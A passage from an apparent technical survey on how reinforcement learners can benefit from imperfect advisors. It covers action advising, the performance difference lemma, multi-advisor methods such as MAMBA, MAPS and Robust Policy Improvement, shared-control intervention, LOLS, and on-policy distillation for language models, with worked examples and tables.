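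Learners prepared with state values started near zero and rose without a collapse. When the advisor picked up the key or opened the door at random, they approached 0.9 within about 500,000 steps. An advisor already standing in front of the key or the door soon hits on the right action, so these cases were easy, and both advisors scored about 0.88 by themselves. Of the two cases described earlier, the advisor that walked to the door at random delayed the learner only a little, while the one that searched for the box at random delayed it far longer. The weakest pair combined random walking to the door with a random search for the box. Its learners levelled off at about 0.6, with large differences between runs, while learners with most other pairs reached a high return by 1 to 1.5 million steps.

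State values were clearly the better preparation here, but the experiment doesn't show that copying actions caused the collapse, because the two methods also differed in whether they kept failed episodes and how they estimated returns.

The study also can't show whether an advisor worse than a competent learner would help, because the unaided learner made no progress on this task. And where the advisor lacked a skill, it acted at random rather than consistently choosing wrong actions. In the lock, an advisor that guesses at the fifth step still opens it half the time on its own, so it is far better than one that always errs there.

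### When the learner can manage alone

Some older evidence comes from Atari games, where learners reach high scores even without advice. *An Enhanced Advising Model In Teacher-Student Framework Using State Categorization* (Anand, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) used advisors saved partway through such a learner's training. The advisor suggested an action and also placed the current state in one of six categories, from least to most promising. The learner stored this advice in a separate memory, the Advice Replay Memory, and kept training on it, giving it less weight over time.

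On the game Qbert, the advisors averaged 3,500, 5,000, 6,500 and 9,000 points. Learners with suboptimal advisors learned faster and eventually outscored their advisors. Better advisors generally helped more, although one with 70% of the top score was about as useful as the best. Learners with a budget of 10,000 suggestions from the weakest advisor still did better than learners with a budget of 100,000 who received only actions from the best one. In a separate comparison, the state categories contributed more than the suggested actions, which fits Kadkol and Wong's results, but a black-box advisor provides only actions.

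*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test, on 25 simulated control tasks. The advisor and the learner took turns in blocks of up to 100 steps, and the advisor's share shrank as its advantage disappeared. The unaided baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that makes a learner's actions more or less likely according to how well they turned out. On 22 of the tasks, PPO ended with a higher return than the advisor. The advised learner still reached a common performance standard sooner than PPO on 19 of those 22. Its final return was higher than PPO's on 14 of the 22, equal on one and lower on seven, by at most about 12%. An advisor was therefore usually, though not always, worth having even when PPO eventually outperformed it.

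Unlike those advisors, the one in another experiment by Affinita and colleagues was no better than a learner at the start of training. The task was to steer a sliding object across a frozen lake, where a third of the squares were holes and 30% of pushes went off at a right angle. The advisor planned the shortest path without allowing for slips, so it passed too close to the holes and never reached the goal, the only source of reward. PPO never reached the goal either. The learner advised by this planner succeeded in 98.5% of episodes, because it kept the general route but learned to stay away from the holes. Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, with the same advisor, succeeded in 28%. It was at a disadvantage because it lets the advisor play the opening steps without interruption, and this advisor never got near the end of the route.

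Language models can be useful in the same way. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) had a small learner ask a vision-language model for help whenever the learner's action probabilities were nearly equal. The learner carried out the suggestion and trained itself to imitate it. The table compares average returns without the advisor's help, using the best test result from each of three runs.

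| Task | Advisor | Advisor alone | Unaided learner | Advised learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardMaze | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| EZPoints | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EZPoints | Gemma3-27B | −3.40 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| LavaGap | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| LavaGap | Gemma3-27B | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

CardMaze is close to a real version of the lock. The player must pick the right card out of four five times in a row, which a random player does on average once in 1,024 tries. Qwen never managed it alone, but its suggestions were good enough for the learner to find the reward and then pick the right card every time. In EZPoints, where the player builds a sum that equals 12, the advisor with the lower score helped the learner more. An advisor's score is evidently a poor guide to its usefulness for exploration. But a low score doesn't make an advisor useful either,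 and random suggestions did not improve on the unaided learner in any of the six main tasks.

Kadkol and Wong's study lacks a case like LavaGap, in which the player crosses a room through a gap in a strip of lava. The learner already solved LavaGap without advice, and advice from both language models made the result worse. Exploration was not the bottleneck, so the advice could do little to help. Imitation may also have done harm, since a learner that copies a mistake can become confident about it and stop asking for help. These learners trained for only 100,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the harm would have lasted.

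When Bonetta and colleagues left out the imitation, the learner failed on almost every task, even with a perfect advisor. This happened because they used PPO, which learns from the actions the learner itself has chosen. In this system, the advisor's actions could improve the learner's estimates of how good a state was, but without imitation they did not directly change its choice of actions. Q-learning, by contrast, can learn from any action, regardless of who chose it.

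## When the learner compares its own actions with the advisor's

A learner that explores with advice has to try a suggestion to find out how good it is. If it could estimate this beforehand, it could follow the advisor in states where the advisor does better and choose its own actions elsewhere. An advisor with a lower return than the baseline would then still be useful, as long as it is better in some states and the learner can tell which ones.

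### Two situations

Suppose each episode is a single decision in one of two equally likely situations, and the most anyone can earn is 10.

| Policy | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Advisor A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Advisor B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Better of baseline and A | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Better of A and B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each advisor has a regret of 5 per episode, compared with 4 for the baseline, so ρ is 1.25. A learner that followed either advisor half the time, regardless of the situation, would raise its regret by 12.5%. If the learner instead chooses according to the situation, it halves its regret with advisor A alone and eliminates it with both advisors.

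This depends on the learner recognising the situation. If it does so with probability p, choosing between A and B earns 10p on average, and choosing between A and the baseline earns 3 + 5p. Either choice beats always taking the baseline only if p is above 0.6.

### The performance difference lemma

In longer tasks, a choice also affects which states come next, so the learner can't simply compare immediate rewards. It needs continuation values, which are the Q values of whichever policy acts afterwards. If that policy is the advisor's, the advantage of action a is

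A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

This is the gain or loss from taking action a once and then letting the advisor finish, compared with letting the advisor play from the start. The performance difference lemma adds up these single gains and losses:

learner's return − advisor's return = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …].

The states and actions on the right are those of an episode that the learner plays. In *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021), Sun credits the result to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) and derives it by replacing the advisor's moves with the learner's one at a time. If the learner plays the first n moves and the advisor plays the rest, the return equals the advisor's when n = 0 and approaches the learner's as n grows. Each increase of n by one gives the learner one more move and adds γⁿA(sₙ, aₙ) to the return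 on average.

As a simple check in the gridworld, suppose the advisor takes the long route, and goes back up to the top row if it is ever directly above a pit. The learner takes the short route.

| Learner's move | Advisor's V before the move | Advisor's Q for the move | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5.31 | 5.31 | 0 |
| Right | 5.90 | 5.90 | 0 |
| Right | 6.56 | 6.56 | 0 |
| Right | 7.29 | 9.00 | 1.71 |
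| Down | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

The only advantage comes at the fourth move and is discounted three times, so the sum is 0.9³ × 1.71 = 1.25, the difference between 6.56 and 5.31.

To outperform the advisor, the learner must choose moves whose advantage is positive on average in the states it visits. Its choices in other states don't matter, and some of its moves can be worse than the advisor's.

The lemma also applies when the roles are reversed, so that the learner's current policy is the standard and the advisor's suggestions are the changes. Kakade and Langford consider a new policy that makes such a change with probability α and otherwise acts as before. If α is small enough, the new policy is better than the current one when the changes have a positive average advantage in the states the current policy visits.

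This explains why the ten-step lock from the previous section opened more often with an advisor that could never open it alone. A learner choosing at random reaches step k with probability (1/2)^(k−1), and a right choice there raises its chance of success by (1/2)^(11−k). The product is 1/1,024 at every step, so each right suggestion adds 1/1,024 to the total and each wrong one subtracts the same amount. With nine right suggestions and one wrong one, the total is 8/1,024, so occasionally following the advice helps. Always following it drives the success rate to zero, which the total doesn't predict because the approximation holds only for small changes.

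Kakade and Langford can guarantee that advice is safe only if the learner follows very little of it. If returns run from 0 to 1, γ = 0.9 and the average advantage is 0.2, the learner follows 0.5% of the suggestions under their formula and is guaranteed a gain of only 0.005. The learner could follow every suggestion with a guaranteed improvement only if the advisor were better in every state.

### Combining several advisors

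*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) applies the lemma to learners with more than one advisor. Its simplest rule, max-following, follows the advisor with the highest V in the current state. Let f(s) be that highest value. The lemma still holds with any function of the state that is zero at the end of the episode in place of the advisor's V. So to prove that max-following has an expected return of at least f(s) from every state, it is enough to show that its advantage relative to f is never negative.

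Suppose advisor 1 is the best in state s, so f(s) = V₁(s). The learner takes its suggestion, receives r and arrives in s′. Without discounting, the advantage is the average of

r + f(s′) − f(s) ≥ r + V₁(s′) − V₁(s),

because f(s′) is the highest value in s′ and can't be below V₁(s′). The right-hand side averages zero, since V₁(s) is by definition the expected reward plus the expected V₁(s′). Max-following therefore does at least as well, from every state, as the advisor that is best from there.

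A learner can do much better by switching between advisors than by following the best one. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, one advisor always goes left and another always goes right. Each earns a return of 1/2, so a learner that tested both and kept the one with the higher return would also earn only 1/2. Switching between them once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns 1.

Max-following copies a single advisor if that advisor is the best in every state or is the only one. Cheng and colleagues therefore prefer max-aggregation, which picks the action with the largest expected r + f(s′), even if no advisor would suggest it. Like max-following, it never does worse than the best advisor. Neither rule is always better, because f is calculated as if a single advisor will finish the episode, while both rules choose again at every step. In another of the paper's examples, max-following earns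 the maximum and max-aggregation earns 3/4, but if the rewards are rearranged, max-aggregation does better.

*Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also has its learner choose among advisors in each state, but it measures regret against a more ambitious standard, the best possible rule for making that choice. Max-following is one of the possible rules, so this standard is at least as high, and in the left-right example it would be 1. The learner still can't take an action that none of its advisors would take, whereas max-aggregation can.

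### Estimating the values of black-box advisors

A black-box advisor doesn't reveal its V, so the learner has to measure it. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm, MAMBA, repeats the following steps:

1. The learner plays until a randomly chosen step, and a randomly chosen advisor finishes the episode.
2. The rewards from that step onward train a network that predicts this advisor's V.
3. The learner plays a whole episode by itself. It makes actions more likely if they did better than the highest of the predicted values, and less likely if they did worse.

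The learner doesn't even need to see the advisors' actions, but they must be able to take control in the middle of an episode.

A setting called λ determines how far ahead the learner looks in the third step. With λ = 0, it judges each action as if an advisor took over immediately afterwards. With λ = 1, it uses its own rewards to the end of the episode, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. In a pole-balancing task with one advisor, a learner with λ = 0 learned faster than an unaided learner and clearly outperformed the advisor, but did not reach the best possible score. Returns were higher with λ = 0.9, but λ = 0.5 gave lower returns than either 0 or 0.9.

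The advisors in these experiments were partly trained networks. Adding advisors that were strictly worse than the first improved learning, so an advisor's overall return cannot be what matters. The benefit was smaller in more complex tasks, where the learner had to spread a fixed number of episodes over more value estimates. According to Cheng and colleagues, the method needs advisors with some meaningful behaviour, so purely random ones would not work.

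MAMBA spends as many episodes on hopeless advisors as on promising ones. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, avoid this with an algorithm called MAPS. In state s, it hands control to the advisor with the highest value of

V̂ₖ(s) + H √(2 log(2/δ) / Nₖ(s)),

where V̂ₖ(s) is the average return when advisor k has taken over there, Nₖ(s) is how many times it has done so, and H is the number of steps in an episode. The second term is a margin for uncertainty, like the one in Azar and colleagues' method, with δ as the accepted risk of error.

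The margin shrinks slowly. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, an episode has 100 steps and δ is 0.05, the margin after 100 attempts from the same state is still 27 points out of 100. Reducing it to 2.7 takes 10,000 attempts. Learners in large problems rarely visit the same state twice, so MAPS trains several networks for each advisor and uses their disagreement as the margin. This makes the method practical, but the networks can give similar estimates that are wrong.

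Liu, Yoneda and colleagues tested MAPS with three advisors on four simulated control tasks. On three of them, it found better policies than MAMBA, unaided PPO and the best advisor. It did not on the fourth, a walking task, and they suspect that inaccurate value estimates early in training were the cause. In a running task, MAPS soon gave most of its turns to the good advisor, while MAMBA kept dividing its turns equally among the advisors.

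Both methods compare the learner with its advisors even after it has outperformed them. Robust Policy Improvement, which Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) present in *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement*, solves this problem by adding the learner to the list of advisors. This addition allows a learner with only advisor A to earn 8 in the two-situation example.

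The switch from imitation to reinforcement learning then happens separately in each state. Where an advisor has the highest estimated value, the learner tries to match and improve on that value. Where the learner's own estimated value is highest, it tries to improve on its own policy, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Once its own value is highest in every state, the advisors no longer affect its training.

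The algorithm handles uncertainty in this comparison differently in its two steps. When it decides who finishes an episode, it uses optimistic estimates for the advisors and a pessimistic one for the learner. This favors the advisors when the estimates are uncertain, so the learner gathers more evidence about them. When it trains the policy, it is more cautious about advice. If the networks' estimates of the leading advisor's value differ too much, it uses the learner's own value instead.

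Robust Policy Improvement found the best policy on all eight tasks in the main experiment, ahead of MAMBA, MAPS and PPO. On pole balancing, it reached a return of 645 with three advisors but less than 600 with any one of them alone, which suggests that it combined their strengths. Accounting for uncertainty when choosing who finishes an episode improved results by about 40% overall. PPO overtook the imitation-only methods in most tasks with frequent rewards, so switching to reinforcement learning was useful there.

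### When the advisor should take over

Instead of deciding for itself when to use advice, the learner can act freely under an advisor that intervenes. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, compare two triggers for intervening. One fires when the learner is unlikely to choose the actions the advisor would choose. The other fires when

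V(s) − (average Q(s, a) over the learner's actions) > ε,

where V and Q are the advisor's. In other words, the advisor intervenes only if it expects the learner's action to cost more than ε.

Suppose the long-route advisor supervises a learner in the gridworld. When the learner tries to move right from the square above the start, the first trigger fires because the advisor would move up, so the learner never tries the short route. The second trigger does not fire, because the advisor values both moves at 5.90. But if the learner is about to step down into a pit from the next square, the advisor compares −10 with 6.56 and takes over.

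Xue and colleagues derive a bound for each trigger on J, the expected return when learner and advisor share control. Let β be the share of steps on which the advisor is in control. For the trigger based on actions, their Theorem 3.3 states that

|J − J_advisor| ≤ √2 (1 − β) R √(h − c) / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward for one step, h is the average randomness (entropy) of the advisor's policy, and c is the trigger's threshold. The bound has two sides, so it limits how far the pair can fall below the advisor and also how far they can rise above it.

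Their Theorem 3.4, for the trigger based on values, has only a lower limit:

J ≥ J_advisor − (1 − β) ε / (1 − γ).

This follows from the performance difference lemma. The advisor's own actions have an average advantage of zero, and the trigger ensures that the learner's actions have an average advantage of at least −ε, with no upper limit.

The proofs contain some slips. The paper defines β as a weighted share that gives more weight to steps where the two policies differ more, but the argument requires an unweighted share. The entropy h also has the wrong sign in the first proof. Both bounds still hold after these corrections if the set of actions is finite.

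A bigger problem is that the upper limit in Theorem 3.3 is usually larger than any gap that could occur. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100. If the advisor controls half the steps, the theorem allows a gap of about 7,071 × √(h − c), which is below 100 only if h − c is below 0.0002. So the theorem doesn't prove that an imperfect advisor holds the learner back. The gridworld example supports that claim better, as does an example from Xue and colleagues in which a cautious advisor keeps a car behind a slow vehicle and the learner never gets to overtake.

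The experiments provide more direct evidence. Xue and colleagues' algorithm, Teacher-Student Shared Control, first estimates the advisor's Q from 50,000 steps of the advisor's behavior. The advisor then intervenes if the estimated loss exceeds 1.2 or if the ten networks making the estimates disagree too much. The learner receives a small penalty for each intervention and otherwise learns from the rewards with its own Q values.

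The tests of shared control used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 100 road scenes for training and 50 others for testing. The advisors were three versions of a PPO driver, saved at different stages of its training, with high, medium and low performance. Shared control reached a similar plateau with all three within 200,000 steps and outperformed the imperfect advisors. Two earlier methods did much worse with the medium and low advisors, staying close to those advisors' own performance. One uses a trigger based on actions, and the other is an adapted form of Torrey and Taylor's advising, in which the advisor steps in when its Q values for different actions are far apart.

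These methods differ in more than their triggers, but when Xue and colleagues put the action-based trigger into their own algorithm, the algorithm's performance dropped sharply. With the medium advisor, shared control also beat unaided PPO and another standard method, and had fewer crashes and departures from the road during training. Each result is an average of four runs.

The theoretical guarantee was much weaker than these results. With ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, Theorem 3.4 allows a loss of up to 120, whereas the bonus for reaching the destination is 20.

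### Who finishes the episode

The advisor's continuation values work well as a veto, but they can mislead a learner that uses them to choose its actions. In the gridworld, moving right from the square above the start is worth 7.29 if the learner then continues along the middle row. If the long-route advisor takes over after that move, it heads for the top row, and the move is worth only 5.90, the same as moving up. A learner that breaks ties in the advisor's favor will never find the short route, even though its value estimates are accurate.

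Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Their counterexample has two decisions, first a or b, then c or d. The learner can't tell which first choice led to the second decision, so it must use the same rule in both cases. With illustrative numbers, the costs are:

| First choice | Then c | Then d |
|---|---|---|
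| a | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| b | 1.1 | 0 |

The advisor always chooses a and then c, at a cost of 1. Suppose the learner judges each first choice by letting the advisor finish. Since the advisor will choose c, a costs 1 and b costs 1.1, so the learner picks a. At the second decision, c would bring the total to 1 and d would bring it to 0.9, so it picks d. This total is slightly lower than the advisor's, and by its own measure the learner has made no mistakes. Yet changing only the first choice would reduce the cost to 0. More data can't help, because the learner is measuring the cost of b when the advisor makes the second choice, and it needs the cost when it makes that choice itself.

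If the learner finishes the episode instead, it chooses d and discovers that b costs nothing. But then it gets no help from the advisor. Chang and colleagues therefore toss a coin for each trial, so that either the advisor or the learner plays to the end. Once the learner has learned to choose d, the average costs with a fair coin are

a: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95  
b: 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.55,

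and b wins. In this example, the repair works as long as the advisor finishes less than 90% of the trials.

In Chang and colleagues' algorithm, LOLS, the learner follows its policy up to some decision and tries every available action there, with either the advisor or the learner finishing each attempt. The learner then adjusts its policy towards the actions that led to the best results. The algorithm's guarantee limits a weighted sum of how much worse the learner is than its advisor and how much it could gain by changing single decisions. It holds however good or bad the advisor is. If the advisor is terrible, the learner might still have a lot to gain from changing single decisions, but only if it is already far better than the advisor.

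Chang and colleagues tested LOLS on working out the grammatical structure of sentences. A bad advisor chose arbitrarily among the legal actions, and a suboptimal advisor chose the right action when it was obvious and chose arbitrarily otherwise. The table gives the percentage of words that the learner linked correctly.

| Advisor | Advisor finishes | Coin toss | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
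| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Using a coin toss to have the advisor finish only half of the attempts, rather than all of them, makes almost no difference when the advisor is optimal, but improves the result by more than 13 points when the advisor is bad. The learner did slightly better with the bad advisor's help than when it finished every attempt itself, though the two-point difference may be due to chance.

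Accuracy also depends on who plays the opening moves. When the bad advisor played them, accuracy fell below 70% no matter who finished the episode, because the learner never practised recovering from its own mistakes. Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning avoids this by shrinking the advisor's part of the episode to nothing.

The other algorithms avoid the counterexample in different ways. In MAMBA, a higher λ lets the learner make more moves before it relies on an advisor's values. In the gridworld, three such moves raise the value of going right from 5.90 to 7.29. Robust Policy Improvement includes the learner's own value in the comparison, but this helps only after the learner has found something better. The opposite error is also possible. An action can look good because the advisor would finish the job skilfully, even if the learner couldn't.

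None of these repairs guarantees a good policy quickly. Chang and colleagues prove that a learner that improves its policy by changing one decision at a time may need on the order of 2ᵀ changes, where T is the number of decisions, to reach a policy that no single change can improve. A learner that starts with a poor policy may not reach even that point.

### What the comparison requires

To compare its own action with the advisor's, a learner needs some measure of how well each turns out, whereas it can obey a suggestion without knowing the reward. Xue and colleagues name this requirement as the main limitation of shared control. It rules out tasks where a person can demonstrate good behaviour but nobody has defined a reward for it.

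The learner's value estimates must also be accurate enough to identify the better action. In the two-situation example, the baseline and advisor A differ by 4 in one situation and 6 in the other, so the learner always chooses correctly if every estimate is off by less than 2. If the advisor were better by only 0.5, the errors would have to stay below 0.25. Smaller differences between advisor and learner are therefore harder to exploit, though they also matter less in a single decision.

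Small errors add up over many decisions. According to a bound that Kakade and Langford quote, a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimated value can do worse than the policy it started from by as much as 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error. An error of 0.1 can lower the policy's value by 1.8 when γ = 0.9, which is more than the whole difference between the two routes in the gridworld, and by 19.8 when γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, but extra training doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In Cheng and colleagues' guarantee, more rounds average out random noise but not systematic error in the value estimates.

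Finally, the advisor usually has to be available during training. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses the performance difference lemma to show why recordings of an advisor may not be enough. It describes two environments that produce identical recordings but differ in which of two actions is right in a particular state. A learner trained only on recordings enters that state half the time, and its expected loss there, averaged over the two environments, is 1/2. Even unlimited recordings would not reduce this loss. The learner needs information about the states that its own actions lead to, so an advisor that can take over from those states is more useful than recordings of its best work.

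## Whether the learner can carry out what the advisor recommends

An advisor that outperforms the learner in every state can still give it harmful advice. A recommended action may be good only if the right actions follow it, and the learner usually has to choose those actions itself after a single suggestion. The best advisor for a particular learner may therefore be a weaker one whose plans the learner can complete.

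### A risky shortcut

Suppose a shortcut pays 10 to anyone who completes it and −10 to anyone who fails, while the long way always pays 5. An advisor that completes the shortcut 95% of the time values it at

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9,

so it recommends the shortcut. For a learner that completes it only 40% of the time, the same choice is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. Following the advice costs this learner 7 compared with taking the long way.

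The shortcut is worth an average of 20p − 10 to someone who completes it with probability p, and the long way is worth 5, so the shortcut is better only if p is above 0.75. An advisor that completes the shortcut 60% of the time would average 2 from it, so it recommends the long way. This second advisor earns 5 per episode, compared with 9 for the first, but its advice is right for the learner.

The first advisor's recommendation would be fine if the advisor kept helping. Suppose the shortcut takes five equally difficult moves. The learner gets each move right with a probability of about 0.83, and the advisor with a probability of about 0.99. If the advisor chooses three of the five moves, they complete the shortcut 67% of the time, which makes the shortcut worth 3.4, less than the long way. If the advisor chooses four, they complete it 80% of the time and it is worth 6.0. An advisor with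 a limited number of suggestions should therefore recommend this shortcut only if it can choose nearly all of the moves.

Advice that lowers the learner's reward at first may still be right over a longer period, because the learner may improve with practice. If 100 attempts at the shortcut would raise its success rate to 90%, the shortcut would then be worth 8, or 3 more than the long way. The learner would lose at most 700 in reward during those attempts and would recover it within about 230 further episodes.

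### Good players as advisors

Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas point out in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this problem is worst early in training, when the learner needs advice most but its policy is very different from the advisor's.

Six Pac-Man players were trained to find out which players make good advisors. Five used Q-learning with different discount factors. The sixth used R-learning, which has no discount factor and judges an action by how far the rewards that follow it exceed the player's average reward per step. Each player then played 500 games alone. The table gives each player's average score and coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average).

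| Player | Average score | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 3,634 | 0.33 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.05 | 2,754 | 0.44 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.2 | 2,668 | 0.47 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.999 | 2,608 | 0.28 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.6 | 2,585 | 0.48 |
| R-learning | 2,493 | 0.28 |

Each player next advised new learners, making one suggestion every four steps until it had made 1,000. The two most helpful advisors were the R-learning player, which had the lowest score, and the Q-learning player with γ = 0.999, which came fourth. They also had the steadiest scores. The R-learning player improved every kind of learner it advised, but learners with γ = 0.2 did significantly worse with advice from the player with the same discount factor than with no advice.

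Fachantidis and colleagues conclude that the best performers are not always the best teachers, and that the variation in an advisor's scores matters as well as the average. An erratic player may rely on plans that fail when one step goes wrong, which would make it a poor advisor, because occasional advice has to be good whatever the learner does next. But they did not test this explanation, and their follow-up experiment provides only weak evidence that variation matters. They trained 30 Q-learning players with identical settings and had each one advise a learner. The learner's score had a correlation of −0.3 with the advisor's coefficient of variation and 0.3 with the advisor's average score. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, and only barely. The two measures also overlap, because the coefficient of variation is calculated using the average. The results therefore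 don't show that steadiness is a much better guide to an advisor's usefulness than its average score.

The advisor with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 was among the most helpful even to short-sighted learners, so the researchers did not find that advisors and learners need similar discount factors. They had warned that a far-sighted advisor might mislead a short-sighted learner that won't follow the plan to its end.

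A learner may also be unable to keep up a policy because it perceives less than the advisor does. If the advisor recommends different actions in two situations that look the same to the learner, the learner can follow the advice while it lasts but can't tell which action to take once it stops. Fachantidis and colleagues therefore propose judging advice by how quickly it brings the learner to the best policy the learner could sustain alone.

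An expert may also know little about the states in which a less skilled learner ends up. Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, studied this with a simulated robot that has to wipe a table and move a cup out of the way. The task has 53 states and two routes to completion, one longer than the other. They trained 100 agents and picked out three:

- a specialist in the shorter route, which earned an average reward of 0.11 per training episode
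- a specialist in the longer route, which earned −0.18
- a "polymath" that had used both routes about equally, and earned −0.004.

The first specialist had never visited some of the states on the longer route, so it had no basis for choosing an action there. The polymath had visited every state.

Cruz and colleagues then had the first specialist and the polymath advise 100 new learners each, with a 25% chance of advice. Learners with the specialist did slightly better than unaided ones at first, but the difference had mostly disappeared after 400 episodes. Learners with the polymath improved faster and reached a higher reward. The polymath could give good advice wherever the learner went, which is different from coverage, discussed earlier, which concerns where an advisor leads the learner. The comparison used only one advisor of each kind, so other differences between the two may have contributed.

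In a further test, learners did about as well with advice that was right 80% of the time as they did without advice. When 95% of the suggestions were right, they did nearly as well as with perfect advice. This may help explain why gaps in an advisor's knowledge do so much harm in this task. A wrong move can end the episode in failure, so an advisor that doesn't know part of the task can easily cancel out the benefit of its good advice elsewhere.

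### Advice from a different task

An advisor trained on a different task may recommend a plan that no longer works for anyone, including itself. Campbell, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Introspective Action Advising for Interpretable Transfer Learning*, try to detect such cases by comparing how well the advisor could expect to do from the same state in the two tasks. The advisor makes a suggestion only if

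|V_new(s) − V_old(s)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a threshold that the designer sets. V_old comes from the advisor's original training. To estimate V_new, Campbell and colleagues copy the advisor's value network and continue training it on the rewards that the learner collects in the new task, with a correction for the fact that the learner chose many of the actions. The advisor stays silent until this estimate has had time to adjust, and afterwards it gives advice less and less often.

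In one test, the advisor had learned to walk to a goal through four connected rooms with open doorways. In the new task, one door was locked and the learner first had to fetch a key. The advisor's training had not included keys, so it recommended walking straight to the door. The comparison filtered out this advice but allowed the advisor's recommendations again once the door was open. Learners with this filter earned 66% more reward than unaided ones, compared with 48% more when the advice faded over time without a filter. Constant, unfiltered advice produced no useful policy.

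Campbell and colleagues also used an advisor trained on the Atari game Air Raid to help learners with ten other games. The table compares the learners' rewards with those of unaided learners after 10 million steps.

| Method | Games improved | Worst result | Median | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, fading advice | 9 of 10 | −10% | +4.6% | +99% |
| Fading advice only | 7 of 10 | −48% | +5.4% | +93% |

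The filter mainly prevented large losses and made little difference in the typical game. The comparison somewhat overstates even this benefit, because Campbell and colleagues tried up to three thresholds and reported the best result.

The filter checks only whether the advisor could still carry out its plan. If a bridge on the shortcut had collapsed, the advisor's estimate would fall from 9 to −10, and the advisor would stop recommending that route. But if the bridge is intact and the learner is clumsy, the advisor's estimate remains 9 in both tasks, so the filter lets the bad advice through.

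### When a language model scores every token

Researchers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution and receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A solution may contain thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a single reward doesn't reveal which of them helped. On-policy distillation uses a second model as an advisor to provide more detailed feedback:

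1. The learner writes a solution.
2. For each token, the advisor calculates how likely it would have been to write the same token at that point.
3. The token's score is A = log(advisor's probability / learner's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

For example, if the advisor gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the learner gives it 0.3, the score is log 2, or 0.69. "On-policy" means the advisor scores the learner's own solutions, so its feedback applies to situations the learner gets into. But the advisor's preferences may still depend on how the advisor itself would continue from there.

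Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, prove that moving closer to the advisor can therefore lower the learner's reward. Their Proposition 1 considers a single point s in a solution. Let p(a) and q(a) be the probabilities that the learner and the advisor give to the next token a, and let Q(s, a) be the learner's chance of reaching the right answer if it writes a and then finishes the solution itself. The learner's probabilities now move part of the way towards the advisor's:

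new probability of a ∝ p(a)^(1−ε) × q(a)^ε.

At ε = 0 the learner is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it matches the advisor at this point. Everything the learner does afterwards stays the same.

For small ε, the probability of a changes at the rate p(a) × (A(a) − Ā), where Ā is the average score under the learner's own probabilities. Tokens with above-average scores become more likely and the rest become less likely. Multiplying each change by Q(s, a) and adding them up gives the change in the learner's expected reward:

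rate of change in reward = Cov(A, Q).

The same calculation for the distance between the two models, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives

rate of change in distance = −Var(A).

A variance can't be negative, so the learner gets closer to the advisor whenever the two models differ. The covariance is positive only if the advisor tends to favour tokens from which the learner can finish successfully. If the covariance is negative, a small step towards the advisor makes the learner worse.

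Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two routes to an answer.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's probability of choosing it | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Advisor's probability of choosing it | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Learner's success rate on it | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Advisor's success rate on it | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The advisor succeeds 94% of the time and the learner 66%. If the learner moves its choice of route halfway towards the advisor's (ε = 0.5), it takes each route equally often and succeeds 45% of the time. If it copies the advisor's choice of route, its success rate falls to 24%. The advisor prefers route 1, which raises its own success rate by 5 percentage points over the other route but lowers the learner's by 70.

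The harm comes from copying only part of the advisor's behaviour. Distillation also trains the learner on the later tokens, and a learner that matched the advisor throughout would succeed 94% of the time. The proposition therefore shows that imitation can cause harm, but not how often it does so in real models.

Xu and colleagues' remedy uses the checked answer as evidence about Q. If a solution is right, they give more weight to feedback that encourages its tokens and less to feedback that discourages them. If it is wrong, they do the opposite. They never ignore feedback completely, because a right solution may contain bad steps and a wrong one may contain good steps. They also keep the total strength of each solution's feedback the same.

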